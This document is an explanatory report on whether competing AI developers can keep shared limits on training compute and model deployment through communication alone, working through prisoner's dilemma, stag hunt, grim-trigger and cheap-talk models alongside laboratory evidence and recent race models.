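# Shared limits on AI compute and deployment: can developers and regulators keep them by communication alone?

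## What the shared limits are and why each developer is tempted to exceed them

A shared limit on AI development is a cap that several competing developers promise to keep at the same time, either on the computing power ("compute") they use for research or on the release of what that research produces. In the simplest case, two companies of about equal strength agree with a regulator that, for the next two years, neither will train a model with more than a stated amount of computation. Both publish the promise. The regulator may visit and ask questions, but it cannot fine anyone, and neither company can sue the other. Each company would earn more by exceeding the limit while the other kept to it. Can communication alone keep both companies within the limit, or does someone need the power to punish violations?

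The question is now practical. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to ask the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing the whole field. By September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

### Limits on compute and limits on deployment

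The simplest compute limit is a ceiling on a single training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states prohibit runs above a threshold, ensure that new chips go only to monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the threshold pointless. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that such a ceiling can either slow the parties or stop them altogether. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets a monitoring threshold of 10^22 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach it. The drafters would rather limit what a trained system can do, but they use computation because it is the proxy they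 have.

A ceiling on single runs leaves a developer free to do any number of smaller ones, so some proposals cap research compute as a whole. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) focuses on the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. In its example, pacing (developing no faster than safety work allows) cuts that share from 66% to 20%. But a cap on the share doesn't stop the total from growing. If a company's compute doubles every six months, the rate *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes in its model of a pause between two countries, then after a little over ten months 20% of the total is as much compute as the original 66%. After that, the company does more capability research than when it signed, though still less than it would have done without the cap. To keep the absolute amount down, the parties have to limit growth as well.

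Deployment limits govern who may use a finished model, and when. In a staged release, the developer gives a small group access to the model, then expands access as evidence comes in. A hold delays release until the model has passed agreed tests. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) is an early scheme of this kind, in which developers pause together based on model evaluations. Restricted access makes the model public but reserves a sensitive capability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, for vetted users.

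A limit on deployment has to cover use inside the company, because a developer can keep a model from the public and still use it to help build the next one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to develop its successors, with an exception for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) think rules on deployment need to be backed by rules on development, because a copy of a model can be stolen and runs on relatively little hardware.

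Oversight bodies check compliance. They may be regulators, government testing institutes, private auditors, or an international inspectorate like the one in the draft treaty, whose staff could look at the data used in monitored runs. Their powers differ greatly. The regulators in Amodei's proposal could block a training run or a release. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies agreed, under a voluntary White House accord, to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety, which is a much weaker power than blocking a run or a release.

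### Why compute is the thing to count

Sastry and colleagues identify four properties of compute that help an overseer control it. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. Chips are physical objects, so a seller or a state can keep them from someone. Inspectors can count them and check their specifications. Very few firms make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of contract production for the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that TSMC depends on. The researchers rate compute "high" on all four properties. They rate algorithms "low" on how easily anyone can detect their use or exclude people from them, and data "low" on detection and on concentration of supply. These ratings are expert judgements from 2024, not measurements, but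 their ordering is hard to dispute.

A cap on operations that constrains developers this year may not in three years, because better algorithms steadily lower the compute needed for any given capability. Some dangerous systems may never need much compute. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures better than people can and took about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the threshold at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

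A limit could instead apply directly to capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models cut text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and would put them nearer to any fixed limit even if they were no more capable. Counts of computing operations are easier to compare between companies, though auditors still need conversion rates between types of chip. The choice of measure matters for the two companies in the opening case because a promise is worth little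 if they cannot agree on whether one of them has broken it.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Call going over the cap while the other party keeps it *defection*. Four numbers then describe a developer's position. T is what it gets by defecting alone, R what it gets when both keep the cap, P what it gets when both go over, and S what it gets by keeping the cap while the other goes over. The base example sets T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with A's payoff first in each cell:

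| | B keeps the cap | B exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the cap | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A exceeds the cap | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The units mean nothing; the order does the work. If B keeps the cap, A gets 5 by exceeding it and 3 by keeping it. If B exceeds it, A gets 1 by doing likewise and 0 by holding back. Exceeding is better for A in both cases, the same goes for B, and so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call any situation with T > R > P > S a prisoner's dilemma. (They usually add that 2R should be more than T + S, here 6 against 5, so that the parties cannot do better by taking turns at cheating.)

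In a single round with these payoffs, the more A trusts B to keep the cap, the more A gains on average by exceeding it. Let p be the probability A assigns to B keeping the cap. A earns an average of 3p by keeping it and 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, by exceeding it. Exceeding the cap therefore earns A an extra 1 + p, which is positive whatever p is and grows as p rises. By contrast, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) puts trust first among five factors that favour cooperation between AI companies; the other four amount to changes in R, S, T and P.

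If T is 2 instead of 5, a lone defector does worse than a party to mutual restraint. This game is called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Keeping the cap still earns 3p, and exceeding it earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so keeping it is better when p is above one half. Restraint is the best reply to restraint and defection is the best reply to defection. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and the parties need to reassure each other that they will keep the cap. In this game, enough trust makes restraint the better choice, as Askell and colleagues hope.

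So which game are AI developers in? Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) has an answer in its headline, but it depends on things that people dispute. Gan's model is useful because it builds the four payoffs from parts. Each country puts a value of 1 on surviving and a further 4 on strategic control, which the two split evenly if they act alike and which goes entirely to a country that advances alone. Developing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. In this report's letters:

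- R = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- P = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

That is a prisoner's dilemma. But if the risk from a lone advance rises and everything else stays the same, T falls. T equals R when the risk is 34%, and above that the same two countries are in a stag hunt. Gan chose these values for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so 34% is not an estimate. Developers' incentives depend on risk in the same way. Two developers can sign the same cap, yet one can be in a prisoner's dilemma because it thinks a secret breach is fairly safe, while the other is in a stag hunt because it thinks a breach is reckless.

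### How far the limit resembles a commons

Much of the evidence on communication and punishment comes from studies of common-pool resources, such as fisheries, which are hard to keep people out of and where each user's take leaves less for the others. Sastry and colleagues say their emphasis on visibility and enforcement draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage such resources. Whether the findings apply to AI depends on what the shared resource is.

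Chips will not do, since a company owns its chips and can lock the door. Nor will algorithms, which one developer can use without leaving less for another. The thing that runs down is the margin between what AI systems can do and what people know how to make safe. Advances in capability eat into the margin and safety research restores it. In Gan's model the danger in any month is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S*),

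where F is the level of capability, h the danger of having systems at that level in use, k the danger of pushing beyond it, and S* the stock of safety knowledge (Gan writes plain S, which already has another meaning here). A year of safety research at the ordinary rate multiplies the danger at every later level by about 0.36. A pause removes the second term in the bracket while knowledge goes on accumulating, rather as a closed season lets a stock recover.

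The comparison to a fishery holds on the central point, which is that whoever takes more keeps the gain while everyone shares the damage. Gan's simulations show how strong the temptation to free-ride can be. When the leader is six months ahead, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27% if both pause. The follower can therefore keep racing and still get nearly all of the safety benefit of a joint pause. These figures depend on scenario inputs and on the strong assumption that the first country to finish the race also ends the danger from the other, but I expect some free-riding under most assumptions.

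The comparison with a fishery is weaker in other respects. A fishery may have hundreds of boats, while Sastry and colleagues estimate that there are tens of frontier developers. That should help restraint, because a small group can all talk to and monitor each other. The other differences make restraint harder. A fisher who overfishes gets more fish but not control of the fishery, whereas the first developer to reach a new kind of system may lock in customers, chips and researchers. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers often do better, by learning from the leader's mistakes and free-riding on its research, so the prize for being first, and with it T, could be smaller than developers suppose.

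Fishers who see the catch falling can cut back next season, but AI developers who use up too much of the safety margin might have a single accident and no later chance to cut back. A threat to retaliate later also does little to deter a developer that expects one decisive round. Fishers can survey the stock, at least roughly, but nobody has a good way to measure the safety margin. Askell and colleagues called the ability to measure the expected harms of particular systems "extremely limited" in 2019, and Pachocki was still asking for a common yardstick in 2026. An experiment with a visible pool that renews itself over many rounds therefore leaves out several of the things that make a breach tempting here.

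### Talk, promises and penalties

The meeting in the opening case is *unstructured communication*, meaning free discussion with no fixed message format and no way to bind anyone to what they say. Game theorists would call the promises made there *cheap talk*, non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. Such promises can change what A believes about B but not the payoffs in the table, so a developer that defects alone still gets 5, however friendly the meeting was.

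A binding contract does change the payoffs in the table, because a court or regulator outside the agreement will penalize whoever breaks it. If the fine for exceeding the cap is 3, defecting alone yields 2 and mutual defection yields −2, so each developer does better by keeping the cap whatever the other does. Any fine above 2 has the same effect, as long as the developer expects to pay it.

Where no outsider can do this, the parties may punish each other. A *costly sanction* is a penalty that also harms the party imposing it. Suppose A discovers B's breach and can give up 1 to take 3 from B. B would drop from 5 to 2, less than the 3 it would have had by keeping its word, so the prospect should deter it. But A would drop from 0 to −1, and if B suspects that A won't accept that loss, the threat fails. If A instead abandons the cap too, it rises from 0 to 1. Gan's model relies on this kind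 of response. In it, the betrayed country restarts its own programme because racing is better for it than waiting. That threat is easy to believe, but carrying it out ends the limit for everyone.

Some arrangements bind companies more than a promise but less than a contract. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, through a channel where misreporting carries penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later move to a channel with more serious liability, such as financial disclosures. A company could still exceed its cap without being fined, but it could be penalized for falsely claiming to have kept it.

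## When repeated dealings alone can hold a limit

In a single round with the base payoffs, each developer does better by exceeding the cap, whatever the other does. But the two companies in the opening case have agreed on a cap for two years. If they disclose their compute every quarter, each can see in April what the other did between January and March and change its own plans. A developer considering exceeding the cap must then weigh one quarter's gain against what it loses afterwards, when the other exceeds the cap too. That loss may deter it even without a regulator or fine.

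### The grim trigger

The harshest response to a violation is the *grim trigger*, in which each party keeps to the cap until someone exceeds it, then exceeds it forever. Whether this deters anyone depends on how much the parties value future payoffs, which economists express with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A payoff next period is worth δ times the same payoff now, and a payoff two periods away is worth δ² times as much. The factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the dealings stop. If a company values next quarter's profit at 95% of this quarter's and sees a 90% chance that the agreement will still be running, its δ is about 0.86 (0.95 × 0.90).

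Suppose B plays the grim trigger. If A keeps the cap throughout, it earns R in every period, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If A exceeds the cap now, it earns T once and P in every later period, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in all. Keeping the cap is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A cheater gains T − R in the period of the breach, and its payoff then falls by T − P. The base payoffs give a minimum δ of (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Keeping the cap is worth 15 and breaking it 9 when δ is 0.8, but 5 and about 5.7 when δ is 0.4. The threat is also believable in this game, because A gains by abandoning the cap once B has done so.

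A minimum δ of 0.5 looks easy to meet, because few companies are so impatient that they would value a profit half as much if it came three months later. If a developer's δ does fall that low, it is more likely because the developer doubts there will be a next period in which anyone can punish it.

Meeting the condition makes mutual restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If B will exceed the cap in every period whatever A does, A's best reply is to do the same, however patient they both are. Mutual defection is therefore always an equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by changing its strategy alone. Under the *folk theorem*, almost any other pattern of play can also be an equilibrium if the parties are patient enough and each averages more than the 1 it can secure for itself. For example, A might exceed the cap every fourth quarter while B always keeps to it, which gives A an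 average of 3.5 and B 2.25. B would resent this arrangement but would do worse by starting a permanent race.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) begins by quoting the economist Jean Tirole, who called this multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". The survey draws on experiments to find out which equilibria people reach.

### What people do in the laboratory

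The survey pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 studies of the prisoner's dilemma, in games where each player saw exactly what the other had done. Experimenters create a δ of 0.75 by telling players that the game has a 75% chance of continuing after each round. In most of the studies, people played many such games, usually with a new partner each time.

Players cooperate more when the discount factor δ is high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. In the first game, 51% of players cooperated in the opening round when δ was high enough, and 34% did when it was too low. By the seventh game, the figures were 49% and 14%. With practice, people mainly learned to stop cooperating where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette take this to mean that a necessary condition for experienced players to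 cooperate is that cooperation can be an equilibrium.

Meeting the condition is not enough to ensure cooperation, since about half the players defected even where they could have sustained cooperation. The survey covers fourteen payoff tables that experimenters combined with a δ of 0.75. All fourteen met the condition, yet cooperation in the seventh game ranged from 0% to 76%.

Much of the variation comes from doubt about the other player. In the grim-trigger calculation, A knows that B will restrain itself at first. Suppose B plays the grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always exceeds the cap. With a δ of 0.75 and the base payoffs, A earns 12 by playing the grim trigger against a grim-trigger player and 3 against a constant defector. If A always exceeds the cap, it earns 8 against the grim-trigger player and 4 against the defector. Restraint is better for A when p is above 0.2.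 At a δ of 0.6, p has to be above 0.5, and at a δ of exactly 0.5, A would need to be certain that B plays the grim trigger.

Game theorists call cooperation *risk dominant* when a 50% chance that the other player will cooperate is enough to justify it. Here that requires a δ of at least 0.6. Where cooperation met this stricter condition, 56% of players cooperated in the seventh game and 63% in the fifteenth. Cooperation rates were high only where players needed very little confidence in their partner to justify cooperating. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also starts from players' doubt about their partners, and argues that talk reduces this doubt but doesn't remove it.

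S, the payoff from keeping the cap when the other developer breaks it, isn't in the formula for the minimum δ, but it strongly affects how confident A must be in B. If S falls from 0 to −10, because a developer that is left behind might lose its business for good, the minimum δ is still 0.5. But at a δ of 0.75, A needs to be about 73% confident in B instead of 20%. One of the worst results in the survey came from a game of this sort, in which a betrayed player lost eight times what it would have gained from mutual cooperation.

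Players in these experiments risk a few dollars, while a company risks far more and can hire economists. The comparison is loose, but two of the findings probably carry over. AI developers will not get fourteen practice games, so the modest gap in first games may be the better guide to how they would behave. Experience with one partner also affected how players treated the next. They were 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating if their last partner had done so. Developers that have seen other pledges fail would presumably start with less confidence in a new one.

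Few players cooperated unconditionally. Most behaviour fitted one of three strategies: constant defection, the grim trigger, and tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found something similar when they presented the task as an AI race. People played in pairs, and in each round each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Each unsafe choice raised that player's chance of a setback at the end, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. People chose the unsafe option about as often with a 90% ceiling as with a 60%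 one. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind.

The researchers found those last two patterns in exploratory analysis, after the hypotheses they had registered in advance failed, so the evidence is weaker than a planned test would give. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hit everyone. Still, the effect of falling behind suggests a limitation of the standard repeated game, in which every round uses the same payoffs and no player can be ahead.

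### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a lead carries over from one moment to the next, and so does danger. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, from speed 0 (a pause) to speed 1 (a race), and can change speed at any time. The model has these parts:

- A₁ and A₂ are the firms' capabilities, which grow at the speeds the firms choose.
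- X is the safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
- D is the distance by which the more capable firm is above the threshold: the larger of A₁ and A₂, minus X.
- λ(D) is the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives. It is zero while D is zero or less. Above the threshold it is positive and can grow with D. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.
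- α and β describe profits. Firm 1 earns e^(αA₁ − βA₂) at each moment, so its own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, with α larger than β.
- r is the rate at which the firms discount later profits.

If both firms start on the threshold, they can pace, developing at speed g to stay on it without danger, or race, moving above it at speed 1 − g. Since the hazard may climb during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much to the firms as the actual hazard does.

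The outcome depends on how this number compares with two possible losses in profit growth. When both firms slow down from 1 to g, each loses (1 − g)(α − β), because each unit of its own slowdown reduces its profit growth by α and each unit of its rival's slowdown adds back β. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α, since its rival still advances at full speed. In the paper's worked example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the two losses are 0.5 and 1.0.

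| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

These results hold for firms that respond only to the current levels of the two capabilities and the threshold, not to past actions. Even under "pacing only", a leader races if safety has fallen too far behind, because waiting for it would cost too much profit. A very dangerous technology favours pacing among firms near the threshold, but it will not necessarily bring back a firm already far past it.

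The example has an effective hazard of 0.9, in the middle region, and a discount rate r of 3. Per unit of current profit, pacing together from a tie is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 0.4, and racing together is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 0.3448. Both firms therefore prefer pacing together, but racing together is also an equilibrium.

To see why, suppose firm 1 is at the threshold with a capability of 0.2, firm 2 is slightly behind at 0.1, and firm 2 will race whatever happens. If firm 1 slows to the speed of the threshold, firm 2 catches up after 0.2 units of time. Firm 1's profit stays constant over that time, because its own progress adds exactly as much as its rival's takes away, and this safe interval is worth 0.1504. Both firms then race from a tie, which is worth 0.3448 to firm 1, or 0.1892 after discounting. Slowing down is therefore worth 0.3396 in total, less than the 0.3448 firm 1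 would have had by racing at once and keeping its lead.

The loss is only 1.5%. If firm 2 instead joined in pacing once it had caught up, the same arithmetic would give firm 1 about 0.370, or 7% more than racing. So firm 1 should slow down if it thinks the chance of that response is above about 17%. In the racing equilibrium, it puts that chance at zero. The lead here is small and the numbers are illustrative, so 17% is no guide to what a real company would need. But the example suggests that two firms can be stuck in a race that neither has much reason to prefer.

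*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a UChicago News article, describes a different model, in which competitors should slow down too if one company can convincingly commit to going slower. Whether the commitment is convincing matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's racing equilibrium, the rival sees the slowdown but keeps racing, since it expects the leader to return to full speed.

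More danger makes restraint easier in the three-region model, just as a high enough risk turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) got a similar result by simulating a population of 100 AI researchers who tend to copy whichever behaviour brings better results, with no one to enforce the norms. Cooperation did best when groups were small, cooperating required little sacrifice, and people thought failure was likely to hurt them.

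In both models, the parties respond to the danger they perceive. Fudenberg and Koh's firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits, so harm to everyone else doesn't restrain them. Patience helps sustain a limit, and so does faster safety research, because it narrows the gap in growth between racing and pacing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to D, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of danger even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

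Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms respond to past behaviour, which brings back the grim trigger, where each firm paces as long as both have paced and races forever after any departure. In the base game, a cheater gets T for a whole period before anyone reacts. Here the firms watch each other continuously, so a firm that speeds up meets a race at once and gains almost nothing. The grim trigger therefore works only if pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, pacing is worth 0.4 and racing 0.3448. The result also requires that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, so that each firm would want to race once the other did. It weakens if firms can hide internal models from each other, since a cheater can then build up a lead before its rival responds.

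In the lowest region, the threat of a future race cannot deter firms from racing now, because each firm can guarantee itself the value of racing, which is more than pacing offers. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, racing is the only equilibrium when they start tied on the threshold, whatever promises and threats they make.

### What the threat depends on

A grim trigger deters cheating only if the cheated party can still retaliate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that has paused can resume at any time, but a real developer that has held back for a year may have lost researchers to its rival or leased its chips to someone else. Their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026) treats the extreme case, in which every stop is permanent. A firm then can't threaten to restart, and it stops only because it expects its rival to see it stop and do the same.

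If the firms cannot be sure of seeing a stop at once, they lose the threat of retaliation. If each also suspects that the other might be a type that never stops, the result depends on how much they trust each other. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

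The injured party must also want to carry out its threat. If racing together is so dangerous that P is −1 instead of 1, and the other base payoffs stay the same, the formula gives a minimum δ of one third, which makes the limit look easier to hold. But once B has broken the cap, A gets −1 if it joins the race and 0 if it keeps holding back, so A would rather hold back, and B can cheat without fear of retaliation. These are the payoffs of the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way. A could still deter B if B expected A to race until B backed down, but B could just as well expect A to give way.

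Fudenberg and Koh's model partly avoids this problem. Above the upper cutoff, the threat of a permanent race is not credible, because a leader would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does. But pacing no longer needs the threat there, because a firm tempted to leave a tie on the threshold fears disaster as much as its rival does. Parties that differ in how much they fear disaster, or in what they stand to win, cannot rely on this. In a harsher variant of Gan's model, where a race carries an 80% risk, the leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach, so no amount of monitoring deters the other country.

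The calculation also assumes that a breach can't settle the contest. Suppose a breach has a probability b of producing a breakthrough before anyone reacts, after which the cheater earns T = 5 in every period and nobody can punish it. If no breakthrough comes, the grim trigger applies as before. With the base payoffs, A keeps the cap only if b is no more than 1 − 1/(2δ). This limit is 44% at a δ of 0.9 and rises only to 50% as δ approaches 1. More patience eventually stops helping because it raises the value of a permanent lead as well as the value of permanent restraint.

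People disagree about whether AI has a finishing line of this kind. In 2019, Askell and colleagues thought the case for one was speculative and that companies might instead be in a perpetual race, in which they keep trying to stay ahead of each other. Repeated dealings could do much more to hold a limit in a perpetual race, at least until one company's lead becomes entrenched.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a contest to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), with no later rounds to punish anyone. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. With enough firms in the market, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that holds back would still be hit by a catastrophe that a rival caused.

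### The last round

The cap in the opening case runs for two years, or eight quarters. In the eighth quarter, neither company has any future cooperation to protect, so each does better by exceeding the cap, as in a single round. Both know in the seventh quarter that restraint won't prevent this, so they exceed the cap then as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter, so in theory a limit with a fixed end date and no penalties fails from the first quarter.

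Real people don't reason this strictly. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó 2005) compared games with a random end against games with a known last round and the same expected length, and found that people cooperated more when the end was random. But as Dal Bó and Fréchette report in their survey, people playing games with a known end often cooperate early on, and cooperation then collapses as the end approaches. One experiment on contributions to a shared fund found that knowing when the game would end made no difference to average contributions, but made them fall more steeply between the first round and the last. A two-year cap might therefore work for a year or more and fail towards the end, when failure would be worse if the systems are more capable by then.

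An agreement can avoid a fixed end date if it runs until someone gives notice, or if the parties renew it well before it expires. Neither helps when the end date depends on the technology. Suppose both developers expect that in three years AI systems will be able to do most AI research, and that whoever is ahead then will probably stay ahead. Even if they see a one-in-ten chance of meaningful dealings after that date, δ will be at most 0.1 when it arrives, which is too low to sustain restraint. The quarter before that date then becomes a last round too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter back to the present, as it did with the eight quarters.

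Whether developers share a forecast therefore matters. A developer that privately expects a decisive breakthrough but believes its rivals don't can keep the cap for now and plan to break it first. If everyone expects the same breakthrough at about the same time, each has reason to move before the others do. Uncertainty about the date helps somewhat, because the prospect of future losses still deters developers from breaking the cap as long as the chance of another round is high enough. With the base payoffs and a developer that values next quarter's profit at 95% of this quarter's, that chance has to be at least 53%, and considerably higher if the developer also doubts whether its rival means to keep the cap.

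## What talk without enforcement can and cannot change

A developer that would keep the cap if it trusted its rival still has to find out whether it can, and the cheapest way is to ask. Anyone who thinks that talk can replace sanctions is relying on something like this argument:

1. When a party says it will keep the limit, the others learn something about what it will do.
2. A party that expects the others to keep the limit prefers to keep it too.
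3. If someone breaks the limit, or seems to, the parties can agree on a response that makes breaking it a bad bargain.
4. Where self-interest runs out, people keep promises anyway, and companies do the same.

Communication alone can keep a limit in place, so nobody has to pay for sanctions. But if a party would gain by cheating while everyone else complies, and later retaliation does not deter it, only the promise itself could stop it from cheating.

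### What a promise to hold back tells a rival

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) set two tests for a statement about what the speaker plans to do. The statement is *self-committing* if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. When two friends want to eat together and one names a restaurant, the statement passes both tests, and the other can safely go there.

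With the base payoffs in a single round, A's message "we will keep the cap" fails both tests. If B believes A and holds back, A gets 5 by exceeding the cap and 3 by keeping it. Whether or not A plans to keep the cap, it also wants B to hold back, because that raises A's payoff from 0 to 3 if A keeps the cap and from 1 to 5 if A exceeds it. An honest developer and a cheat would therefore send the same message, so B learns nothing from it. Even if B were certain that A would keep the cap, B would do better by exceeding it.

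Claims about facts can also lack credibility. Suppose A's tests suggest that the next generation of models will be dangerous. A wants B to believe this and slow down, but A would want the same even if the tests had been reassuring. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a job applicant wants the better-paid post whatever her ability, so her claim to be able carries no information. Vague statements can remain credible when the conflict of interest is small, because a speaker who wants to exaggerate slightly may find that the next available claim goes too far. B might therefore believe "everyone should stop" but not a precise estimate of the risk, as long as A would have to stop too.

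Talk is more promising in the stag hunt, where T is 2 instead of 5. A developer that expects its rival to keep the cap gets 3 by keeping it and 2 by exceeding it, so a promise to keep it is self-committing. But the promise still isn't self-signalling. A developer that plans to exceed the cap gets 2 if its rival keeps the cap and 1 if its rival exceeds it, so it too will urge restraint. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that such a message is worthless because the speaker would send it whatever it planned to do. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the players cooperate.

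Aumann's objection applies to almost any AI race. It fails only if a developer that plans to race would prefer its rival to race too, which requires T (the payoff from racing while the rival holds back) to be no higher than P (the payoff when both race). That is hard to imagine while developers compete for the same customers.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested Aumann's objection on 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester. Each person played ten rounds, with a new partner every time, and chose between red, which paid well only if both chose it, and the safer blue. In half the sessions, both players first announced what they intended to choose, without having to stick to it. The objection applies only to Game II, where someone who chooses blue does better if the partner chooses red. The researchers later ran two more sessions with Game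 III.

| | Both red | Both blue | Blue against red | Red against blue | Times two pledges of red led to red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game I | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 0 | 137 of 148 |
| Game II | 1,000 | 700 | 900 | 0 | 32 of 130 |
| Game III | 1,000 | 900 | 700 | 0 | 18 of 25 |

Without announcements, pairs in the first two games almost never both chose red. With announcements, they did so 70% of the time in Game I but only 18.5% of the time in Game II. People pledged red at about the same rate in both games, but in Game II they often broke the pledge, and the share of pairs whose choices differed rose from 27% to 47%.

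This is good evidence for Aumann, but choosing red is also riskier in Game II. Red is the better choice in Game I if the partner's chance of choosing red is above 80%, and in Game II if it is above 87.5%. Some of the difference may come from that extra risk, although people behaved much the same in the two games when they couldn't talk. In the stag hunt with T = 2 the threshold is only 50%, so talk might work better there. The players could also send only one fixed sentence to a stranger, whereas two companies can question each other for months.

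Game III shows a different limit. Players had no reason to lie and mostly kept their agreements, but about half the announcements were for blue. Many players used communication to settle on the worse outcome, apparently because the 900 each got when both chose blue was close enough to 1,000.

### Talk helps only if there is a better outcome to agree on

Fudenberg and Koh's race model has a middle region where racing and pacing are both equilibria, and talk could plausibly move firms from racing to pacing there. The lowest region has no better equilibrium for firms to move to, because a firm that believed its rival's promise to pace would respond by racing. This is an inference from the payoffs, since the model has no stage at which the firms talk.

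The more a firm loses when a rival breaks its promise, the more credible that promise has to be. In the worked example of the middle region, a leader should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that its rival will join in pacing after catching up. Even in Game II, people honoured about half of their pledges when both had pledged red. That rate would be enough for this leader, but not for a developer that could lose its business by being left behind, which needed to be about 73% confident when S was −10. Nobody knows whether rival companies would keep their word more or less often than the strangers who played in Manchester, but the comparison suggests that talk works best where a broken promise does little damage.

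Firms that can talk will also pick the equilibrium they like best, which may not be the safest. For some values in the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing beyond the safety threshold, and this gives both firms a higher payoff than pacing does. It exists when the hazard is constant and each firm's own progress raises its profit faster than discounting and danger together reduce it. An overseer that encourages developers to talk therefore has reason to care what they agree to.

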